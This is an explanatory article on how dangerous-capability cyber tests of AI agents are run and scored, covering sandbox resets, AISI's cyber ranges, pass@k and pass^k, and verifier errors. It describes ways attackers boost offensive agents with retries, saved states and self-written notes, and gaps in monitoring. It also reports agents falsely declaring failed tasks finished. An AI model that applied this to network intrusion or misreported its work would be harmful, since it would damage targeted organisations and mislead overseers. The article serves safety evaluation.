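# Resets, unlimited retries and missing consequences in sandboxed tests of dangerous AI capabilities

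## What happens after a failed attempt in a sandboxed test

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's public release, and the results inform decisions about the release. The member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, have each published a framework for deciding when a model's cyber abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

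Most tests that require a model to act, rather than answer questions, concern cybersecurity. The model works as an agent. It writes a command, a program runs the command on a computer and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This can go on for hours with no person involved. To keep the commands off real systems, evaluators run them in a sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, defines a sandbox in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour.

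When an agent fails in a sandbox, evaluators can discard the network it was attacking, start an identical one and let the agent try again. An intruder who fails against a real company may later find that the company has changed the stolen password and that its security team is reading the logs. How well a sandbox score carries over to real attacks therefore depends a good deal on the attacker and the target.

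### Flags and ranges

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a format from hacking competitions. A vulnerable server holds a hidden string of characters, the flag, and the agent has to break in and return it. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the format appeals to evaluators because a program can grade the attempt by checking whether the string matches. The flag check is an example of a verifier, which is anything that shows the agent or its operator that an attempt has succeeded.

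No model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

But a capture-the-flag task tests a specific skill in isolation, and Ghanem complains that the format bears little resemblance to a company's network. The typical task consists of a few Linux machines that can all see one another, so a quick scan shows the agent the whole network. It has few false leads and rarely any monitoring. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. It is meant to be more realistic, with different operating systems and firewalls between the machines. In a range, the agent has to explore, back out of dead ends and use what it found in one part of the network to get into another.

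### One attempt at The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines across four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine.

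An attempt, or run, is one complete try at this, and it begins when software starts a fresh copy of the network. AISI builds its ranges out of virtual machines, which are simulated computers stored as files on a larger server, so making a fresh copy requires little more than loading the files again. Simpler tests work the same way. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, an add-on to AISI's evaluation software, gives each run its own sandbox and can run many at once on rented servers.

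The agent then receives its goal and starts work. Its main limit is the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). On The Last Ones the budget is 100 million tokens, but the model rereads the record of its own work at every step, and this counts toward the budget, leaving less for new work.

Meanwhile, a scorer tracks how many of the 32 steps the agent has completed, but the agent does not see this count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which reuses AISI's data from the range, says that models learned only whether they had completed the task.

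An attempt ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. The software saves the result and deletes the network, along with every crashed service and locked account in it. It then resets the test by starting another copy of the network in its original state, and the agent begins again with no memory of the previous attempt. AISI usually runs this cycle ten times per model.

### Why evaluators build targets that reset

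Safety is the plainest reason. An agent that tries every attack it can think of should do so where it can't hurt anyone.

Money is another reason to reset a range after a failed attempt, because a range costs much more to build than to run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range. One full 100-million-token run on a range cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the first failed attempt ruined Zero Energy, AISI would have spent those months on a single data point. Ghanem says that AISI also often has little time with a model before its release, which favours tests that can be started, graded and restarted automatically.

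Resets also make models easier to compare, because a difference in scores has fewer possible explanations when both models attack the same network from the same starting state. AISI says that a lack of standard set-ups makes results in this field hard to reproduce and verify. On its suite of narrower tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models better, even though it knows this understates what they can do, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A live security team would make comparison harder, since people get tired and also learn, so the tenth attempt would not face the same defence as the first.

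Finally, resets keep attempts statistically independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. Without independence, a result of 3 successes in 10 attempts describes only those attempts and is a poor estimate of the success rate. Independence is easy to lose. When some of AISI's test agents acted on the live internet in July 2026, they set off a security alert and left behind accounts and files that later agents found and reused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

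### The results so far

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. In results AISI published in April 2026, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

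By May, AISI had tested a later version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. Judging by The Last Ones alone, the improvement between the two checkpoints could be luck. Luck is less plausible given the three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

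Since then the range has become too easy for the strongest models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first in AISI's July results, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the full simulation. AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

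AISI cautioned when it reported the April result, and again in July, that the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tooling, and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could on its own attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had gained access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

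Zero Energy closes part of this gap by running endpoint protection, software that watches each machine for malicious activity and can block it. But it has no security team and no incident response, human or AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*), so nobody was there to act on an alert. A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

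### Seven failures on a real network

Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts at The Last Ones in April got, on average, more than halfway through a company's network before stopping. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those steps (32 each), which leaves about 124 for the seven failures, or nearly 18 each.

The model may also have stopped because it ran out of budget rather than because it lacked ability. McFadyen and colleagues warn that this alone can explain a failure, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit. The evaluators probably cut off some of the seven attacks, whereas a real attacker could have paid for more tokens.

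The consequences of seven such intrusions for a real company, and for the attacker, would have depended on four things missing from the range: lasting effects on the target, detection, cost and elapsed time. These are worth considering separately because some attackers face all four and others hardly any.

A failed attack on a real system can have lasting effects that hinder the next attempt, such as a crashed service or an account locked after too many password guesses. Other lasting effects help the attacker. A stolen password will often still work the next day, and an intruder who has reached step 18 of an attack need not go back to step 1. A reset erases both the damage and the progress, so resets may not always make an agent look more capable than it is.

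Some real targets do reset, and a test with free retries represents them well. Anyone who can download a program can attack a private copy, crash it and reinstall it as often as they like without the program's maker knowing. Criminals willing to rob any small company are in a similar position, since a failure at one company usually leaves the next one unchanged. For them, a success rate of 3 in 10 would mean taking over about three of every ten companies they attacked, provided the companies resembled the range.

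If retries are independent and failures have no consequences, a 30% chance of success per attempt becomes a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But a spy who wants one particular company's files faces a non-resettable target, meaning one that keeps the effects of earlier attempts. The spy may get only one attempt, in which case the relevant figure is 30%.

Whether an intruder is detected is separate from how much damage it does. It can alert the security team without breaking any machine, or do a lot of damage that nobody notices for weeks. Resets don't affect successful attempts, but the lack of detection affects how to interpret them. An agent that completes all 32 steps may have done many things a security team would notice, and on a range without penalties it has no reason to be stealthy. The same problem applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy. There were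 no failed attempts for a reset to erase, but a security team might have stopped any of the twelve partway. Ghanem said in early 2025 that the first thing to check was probably whether an agent could avoid getting caught by monitoring, and some evaluators have since added defenders to their tests.

A failed attempt in a sandbox costs little money. Seven attempts that each used the full budget would cost about $600 at Claude Opus 4.6 prices. An attacker working on a private copy of a program pays little beyond a similar bill. An attacker targeting a live company may also lose rented servers and fake accounts, or reveal a secret software flaw that stops being useful once defenders have seen it.

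Real networks also change over the course of an attack, which AISI notes takes human experts many hours, days or even weeks. During that time, employees change their passwords and administrators install updates. A test range without real users doesn't change, and evaluators can run ten copies of it in parallel, whereas an attacker with a single target has to make any repeat attempts on the same changing network. The agents' speed partly offsets this difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to start after a company's staff go home and finish before they return.

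## Counting repeated attempts: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April. An evaluator could correctly report this result as 30%, 71%, 92%, 100% or less than 1%, depending on how many attempts the score covers and whether one of them or all of them must succeed.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It is the relevant measure for a spy who has only one try and for criminals who attack many similar companies once each.

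Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For someone attacking a private copy of a program, pass@100 is a better guide than pass@1.

Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all of k attempts succeed. It matters to a company that lets an agent handle refunds, because each customer's refund has to go right the first time. Attackers need this reliability less often, but an intruder who has to get into three partner companies needs all three attempts to succeed if one failure would warn the others.

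If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The two are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k can only go up and pass^k can only go down, so a score published without its k is almost impossible to interpret.

### Where the measures come from

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave it the form that evaluators use today. They wrote 164 small programming problems, each with unit tests (short programs that check whether code gives the right output). OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and produced at least one working solution for 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

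That is a realistic way to use a code generator, since a programmer can run the tests on every attempt and discard the failures. Chen and colleagues also found that the best settings depend on k. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more random attempts differ more from one another. An evaluator who tunes a model for its best single attempt may therefore understate what it can do with many attempts.

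Pass^k came three years later, in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The metric was meant to measure consistency in systems that would handle millions of conversations. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### Estimating them from a limited number of attempts

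Nobody knows the true probability p. Evaluators run n attempts, count c successes and estimate the measures from those two numbers:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Both formulas are based on drawing k of the n attempts at random without replacement. C(n, k) is the number of possible groups, C(n−c, k) is the number made up entirely of failures, and C(c, k) is the number made up entirely of successes.

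With 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives:

| k | Groups of k attempts | All failures | pass@k | All successes | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 30% | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 120 | 35 | 71% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 252 | 21 | 92% | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation equals the true value. The pass@k formula is unbiased because each of the 120 possible groups of three attempts out of ten has the same probability, (1 − p)^3, of failing entirely. The formula uses the share of groups that failed entirely, and the expected value of that share is therefore also (1 − p)^3. The groups overlap, which affects how much the share fluctuates but not its expected value.

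Substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, as Chen and colleagues showed, and some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. For k = 3, this gives 66% instead of 71%. It is equivalent to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can appear twice in a group, even though a repeated draw is not a new attempt. For pass^k, substituting the observed rate into p^k gives an overestimate, which for k = 3 is 2.7%, more than three times the unbiased estimate.

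An unbiased estimate of pass@k can still be very crude. When k equals n, there is only one group to draw, so pass@k shows only whether any attempt succeeded, as Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* One success in ten attempts gives a pass@10 of 100%, the same as ten successes.

Suppose the true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, which makes the true pass@10 97%. Then 97% of ten-attempt evaluations would give a pass@10 of 100%, and the other 3% would give zero. These results would average 97%, but no single evaluation could give that figure. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate, about 7% to 65%, corresponds to a true pass@10 from about 50% to almost 100%.

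The opposite mistake matters more for safety. If no attempt succeeds, estimated pass@k is zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) notes that this doesn't show that the true probability is zero. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts will fail every attempt in about 35% of ten-attempt evaluations. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts with that agent would almost certainly succeed at least once. Ten attempts also can't provide an unbiased estimate of pass@100, since the formula only works for k up to n.

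### Two suites with the same average

Most published scores are averages over a suite of tasks, so they don't show how success rates vary between tasks, which matters a great deal once retries are possible. For example, an agent might have a 30% chance of solving every task in one suite on each attempt, while in another suite it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Pass@1 is 30% for both. With ten attempts per task, pass@10 is 97% for the first suite and 30% for the second, while pass^10 is practically zero for the first and 30% for the second.

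Real suites fall in between. If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure of about 25% means the model was nearly certain to complete some tasks and much less likely to complete others.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times each on every problem in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One of the models was DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for programming. The middle row of the table below shows its measured scores with one set of tools, and the other rows show what the same pass@1 would imply in the two extreme cases.

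| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every problem were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| If every problem were certain or impossible | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

Applying the formula for five attempts to the 34.4% average would have predicted 88%, which is 35 points too high. Milletarì and Kundu therefore say to compute the measure for each task and then average the results. For the same reason, a reader who has only a suite's pass@1 can't work out what an attacker who keeps retrying could do with the same model.

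### Twenty attempts at 507 office tasks

The difference is large enough to change how the models rank. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a sandbox and benchmark first published in August 2026. Its 507 tasks are set in five fictional businesses and include refunding part of an order, moving a hotel booking and giving an employee access to an application. A second model plays the customer or employee. Before each attempt, the software restores the business's records to their starting state. Afterwards it compares them with the records a correct solution would have left, and any wrong, missing or additional change counts as a failure.

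Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task, or 10,140 attempts per model. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 38 (7.5%) |

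GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than one point apart on pass@1, but their results across repeated attempts are very different. GPT-6 Astra came close to the all-or-nothing pattern, solving 231 tasks on every attempt and 147 on none. Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once, with only 31 exceptions, but it solved few reliably. Of the 18 models, Kimi-K3 ranked sixth on pass@1 and first on pass@20, while Claude Opus 5 ranked first on pass@1 and ninth on pass@20.

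Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, while the unbiased formula gives 13.4%. The difference arises because they used the shortcut (c/n)^k, under which a task solved 19 times out of 20 contributes 36% instead of zero. They chose the shortcut because the unbiased formula gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart on difficult tasks. The shortcut is reasonable for comparing models, but it overstates how often Kimi-K3 would complete 20 attempts without a failure.

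These are office tasks, and models may well rank differently at hacking. But if a cyber suite had produced the same table, Kimi-K3, whose weights anyone can download, would have been the most worrying model in the hands of an attacker who could practise on a private copy of the target. A ranking by pass@1 would have put five models ahead of it.

The choice of measure also affects what counts as progress. Milletarì and Kundu used Thinkingbox to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, while pass@20 barely changed. The training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Such an improvement would help an attacker with one try much more than an attacker with unlimited retries.

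Zhai and colleagues report the opposite pattern for questions that require two linked searches. On a single attempt, their trained and untrained models did about equally well. Over 64 attempts, the trained model answered 81 of 100 questions at least once and the untrained one 77. They conclude that training taught the model to solve new problems. The evidence for that is rather thin. Five questions were answered only by the trained model and one only by the untrained model, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

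### How much a score changes when nothing else does

Most papers on agents report pass@1 from one attempt at each task. To test how reliable such scores are, Bjarnason and colleagues took three models, two sets of tools and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations through the benchmark's 500 problems ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores from each combination's ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview with the simpler set of tools, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%.

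Attempts still varied at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model choose the same words every time. Small rounding differences in the hardware and the way servers group requests can change a word here and there. In an agent, one changed word can change the next command, and the command's output then changes everything after it. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote 93 identical tokens before the wording diverged. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

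Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, evaluators need about 9 passes per agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement and about 36 for a one-point improvement. Many announced improvements are two or three points and were measured with one pass.

Results from a cyber range are much noisier than this, because there are no 500 tasks to average over. More attempts at the same range would help, but only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 results as independent evidence about tasks in general gives a standard error (a measure of the likely error in the average) of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, because there are still only 20 tasks. A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would likewise give a very precise success rate for that range but little evidence about another company's network.

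### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k treat attempts as independent. Resetting the sandbox after each attempt makes them independent, but an attacker has no reason to start from scratch each time. Someone who reads the log of a failed attempt and tells the next agent which approach failed may be more likely to succeed within k attempts than pass@k indicates.

Another assumption is that the target stays the same between attempts. Li and colleagues insist that attempts share no database records, because pass@k becomes unreliable if they do. On a real system that keeps the effects of earlier attempts, the second attempt has a different chance of success from the first. If a failure can end the operation altogether, the calculation also needs a term for that possibility.

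The length of each attempt is fixed too, and extra attempts can't always make up for short ones. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent that doesn't already know the answer has to look up the director and then the nationality, so if it may search only once per attempt, it will fail however often it tries. Similarly, if the shortest route to full control of a network on a cyber range takes more tokens than one attempt allows, pass@k is zero for every k.

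Finally, somebody or something has to recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k attempts when an oracle picks the best one. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. When it made 100 attempts and the unit tests picked the best one, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead submitted the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of 100 attempts disappeared without a reliable way to tell which one had worked.

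### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier that rejects a correct solution usually does limited harm, because the agent can try again until the verifier accepts a correct one. Accepting a wrong solution is worse, because the search then stops.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of producing a correct solution on each attempt and a 10% chance of producing a wrong one that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects everything else, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. Three out of four accepted solutions will be correct, so the overall success rate cannot exceed 75%. It is 59% after three attempts and 74.5% after ten, so further attempts can add at most half a percentage point.

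In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for real models. They let models retry programming problems until a solution passed the standard unit tests, and checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of hidden tests. More of the weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong. For several of these models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt score, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

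Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for accepting a wrong solution. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model with a high penalty it could be zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a solution that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. They exempt tasks with a perfect verifier, such as mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line.

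Capture-the-flag tasks come close to that ideal. An agent is very unlikely to guess a long random string, so a matching flag nearly always means that the agent obtained the real one. Many attackers can check their results equally well. For example, someone trying to take control of a program on their own computer can see whether it worked.

Other checks are weaker. An exploit that works on a private copy may fail against the victim's configuration, and the documents an intruder steals may be decoys. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts and found that 67% looked like successes. In these attempts, the agent had changed something in the records, its last action had produced no error message, and it had declared the task finished. An operator who saw only those signs would have stopped retrying.

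Errors in the evaluators' own verifier also distort pass@k, and the distortion grows with k. If the verifier wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, an agent that can never solve the task will have a pass@1 of 2%, which looks like noise, but a pass@100 of 87%. Evaluators therefore need to read the passing attempts before treating a high pass@k as evidence of a dangerous capability, especially when only one or two attempts passed.

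## Resets and mistakes that cannot be undone

Pass@k describes an attacker whose failed attempts leave the target unchanged. Some attackers can arrange this, and many can arrange part of it. People use "reset" to mean at least four different things, which makes it hard to discuss clearly which part they can arrange.

### Four things called a reset

Restoring the target means returning it to its starting state between attempts, as AISI does with The Last Ones.

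Rolling back means undoing part of an attempt before the attempt ends. An agent in a sandbox can roll back an edit to one of its own files if it saved a copy first, but it usually has no control over the sandbox itself. An agent that crashes a server halfway through a cyber range generally has to manage without that server until the attempt ends.

Switching means abandoning one target and attacking an equivalent one. The damage to the first target remains, but it no longer matters to the attacker.

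Carrying over lessons means starting the next attempt with some knowledge of why the last one failed. This affects only the attacker's memory, not the target.

A standard sandboxed test restores the target and wipes the agent's memory between attempts. In an attack on a single real company, any damage remains and the attacker can learn from earlier attempts. A pass@k score may therefore be too high or too low for such an attack.

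### A copied program, a login page and a replica

Someone who has copied a program to their own machine can reinstall it, make more copies and remember what went wrong. They can also run it inside a virtual machine and save the virtual machine's full state partway through an attack.

Saving the machine's state partway through an attack can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and each try at a stage has a 50% chance of success. An attacker who has to go back to the first stage after every failure will need an average of 2,046 tries, compared with 20 for one who can save the machine's state after each completed stage. A test that restores the target only between attempts can therefore badly understate what an attacker with a private copy could do.

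A login page that locks an account after five wrong passwords looks like the clearest case of a target that doesn't reset. If the lock is permanent and the password is equally likely to be any of 100 candidates, an attacker who wants that particular account gets five guesses and has a 5% chance of getting in.

In a sandbox, the same page can be restored after every lockout. Over ten attempts, an agent that picks five candidates at random each time has a 40% chance of success, and one that remembers what it has already tried has a 50% chance. If the agent has no memory and always starts with the same five candidates, its chance stays at 5% however many attempts it gets.

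Outside the sandbox, the attacker may not need that particular account, and any employee's might do. If ten employees have accounts, each with its own password from the list, five guesses at each account give the same 40% chance of success as ten resets. With 100 employees, the chance is over 99%. So the same login page can be resettable for an attacker who wants any account and non-resettable for one who wants a particular account. Whether it is resettable also depends on the site, because blocking the attacker's internet address after a few errors stops guesses at the other accounts too.

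In the third case, an attacker builds a replica of a company's network to rehearse on. The attacker can reset the replica freely but can't reset the real network, and can use there only what they learned in rehearsal. Suppose each attempt on the replica has a 30% chance of finding a working attack, which gives ten attempts a 97% chance of finding at least one. If 60% of the attacks that work on the replica also work on the real network, the attacker has about a 58% chance of succeeding there. That is nearly twice the replica's pass@1 but well below its pass@10.

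| | Restore the target | Roll back midway | Switch to an identical target | Carry over lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sandboxed test | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Program on the attacker's own machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Login page that locks accounts | No | No | If any account will do | Yes |
| Replica built for rehearsal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company behind the replica | No | Rarely | No | Yes |

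### Stateful and non-stateful environments

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, divide targets into non-stateful and stateful environments. A non-stateful environment can be reset or has identical duplicates, so every attempt can begin from the same point. Their examples are taking apart a program on one's own computer and cracking hashes (scrambled passwords that the attacker has already obtained). A stateful environment keeps the effects of past actions, which change how it behaves afterward. Their examples are a login page that locks accounts and a website that blocks an attacker's address after an attempt to insert commands into its database.

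These classes correspond to resettable and non-resettable targets. The definition treats restoring a target and switching to another as the same thing, which is reasonable, since either gives the attacker a fresh start. But this means that nobody can classify a target without knowing who is attacking it. For example, Wei and colleagues' main example of a stateful environment is a lockout after wrong guesses, yet they class as non-stateful the behaviour of QakBot, malware that guesses passwords for network services. Both can be right if the malware only needs to get into one account or machine, no matter which.

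Other papers on AI agents use "stateful" more loosely, for any environment where the effects of the agent's actions persist within a single attempt. Thinkingbox is stateful in this sense, because a refund the agent issues by mistake stays in the shop's records for the rest of the attempt. But the software restores the records before the next attempt, so Thinkingbox is non-stateful in Wei and colleagues' sense. A benchmark described as stateful may therefore still allow unlimited retries without lasting consequences.

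### Eight GPU-hours to improve an agent

To see how much difference resets make, Wei and colleagues gave an imaginary attacker eight hours' use of one H100 (a data-centre chip that runs AI models), which costs less than $36. The attacker starts with an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model for programming, and can use the time to improve it, but gets no help from a person or a stronger model.

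The tasks come from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues removed ten broken puzzles and split the rest into 54 practice tasks for the attacker and 36 test tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty. With 20 rounds per attempt (a round is one action by the agent and the computer's response), the unimproved agent had a pass@1 of 58% on the test tasks.

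The attacker could improve on this in five ways:

- Retrying, with a fresh copy of the task and no memory of earlier attempts.
- Allowing more rounds in each attempt.
- Prompt refinement. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes itself a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next attempt begins with the note.
- Self-training. The agent attempts the practice tasks, and the attacker trains the model further on the 33 attempts that succeeded.
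- Workflow refinement. The model rewrites the program that decides how the agent plans and uses its tools, and keeps the versions that do best on the practice tasks.

Retrying and prompt refinement need a target that resets. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a summary for general readers, Wei writes that retrying requires an environment where actions leave no permanent trace. The attacker can do the other three before an attack or during a single attempt, so can still use them against a target that allows only one attempt.

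With resets, the best strategy improved the agent by more than 40%. This is relative to the baseline, so the success rate rose from 58% to a little over 81%. Without resets the gains were much smaller. The table shows average results from the analysis of failed attempts by Wei and colleagues:

| What the attacker did | Attempts per task | Tasks failed, out of 36 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
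| Nothing | 1 | 16.2 | 55% |
| Allowed 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 15.1 | 58% |
| Self-training, 5 passes through the data | 1 | 16.8 | 53% |
| Self-training, 10 passes | 1 | 16.6 | 54% |
| Workflow refinement, second version | 1 | 13.2 | 63% |
| Retrying | 10 | 7.0 | 81% |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 6.7 | 81% |

The unimproved agent fails 16.2 tasks in this table but 15.1 by another estimate in the same analysis, which matches the 58% baseline. Differences of about one task are therefore probably noise, including those from the extra rounds and from self-training. The extra rounds also stopped helping at 40. Wei and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that five passes of self-training improved results on the test tasks, but there is no gain in these counts, and the procedure used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours.

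Only workflow refinement clearly helped an attacker limited to one attempt. The agent with a refined workflow solved two or three more tasks than the unimproved agent, a relative gain of 9% to 15% depending on which baseline is right. A ninth version of the workflow, which would have needed more than twice the budget, did no better than the second.

### What the extra attempts bought

Most of the benefit of retrying came early. On average, the second attempt solved another 3.6 tasks, while the tenth added only 0.3. Two attempts would have been enough to reach 82% if every task had been equally hard, but because the tasks varied in difficulty, it took ten to reach 81%.

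Wei and colleagues note that success over k attempts often follows a curve of the form exp(−a × k^−b), which fits their own counts closely with a = 0.54 and b = 0.40. The budget would allow 33 attempts of 20 rounds each. If the curve holds that far, those attempts would together solve about 87% of the tasks. The last 23 attempts would add about as many solved tasks as the third and fourth did.

Prompt refinement did best overall, so Wei and colleagues conclude that a pass@k based on plain retries doesn't capture the full threat. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. After the same number of attempts, the agent with notes was never ahead by as much as one task out of 36, and after ten attempts it was ahead by 0.3 tasks. Refinement also uses more compute per attempt, so eight GPU-hours allow at most 15 attempts with notes, compared with 33 without.

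The notes may have been too simple, or the model too weak to diagnose its own mistakes. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder dates from 2024 and solved, on average, fewer than 3 of the 40 tasks per attempt at Cybench, a harder set of puzzles. A model that can work out why it failed should get more from its notes, so carrying over lessons has probably become more useful since 2024.

The failure records also show that retrying corrects occasional slips but does little for an agent that makes the same mistake every time. On average, the agent failed 2.4 tasks in its first attempt because it wrote a command in a form that the software couldn't read. After ten plain retries, that number fell to 0.1. The number of tasks it failed because it kept repeating the same command fell only from 0.9 to 0.8.

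An attacker can also prevent slips in advance. The refined workflow eliminated the formatting errors on a single attempt, which accounts for nearly all of its improvement. An attacker with only one chance can therefore get some of the benefit of sandbox retries by preparing. On these tasks, that was a minor part of the benefit, since the refined workflow solved three more tasks than the unimproved agent, and ten attempts solved eight or nine more.

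### One chance at a target that never reacts

Both conditions used the same 36 puzzles, and for the stateful condition Wei and colleagues counted one attempt per task instead of several. No account locked and no server blocked the agent in either condition, so the results don't compare a target that allows repeated failures with one that doesn't. Most of the ten puzzles they had removed needed a connection to the competition's servers, several of which no longer worked, so the remaining set leaned towards puzzles that an agent can solve with files on its own machine.

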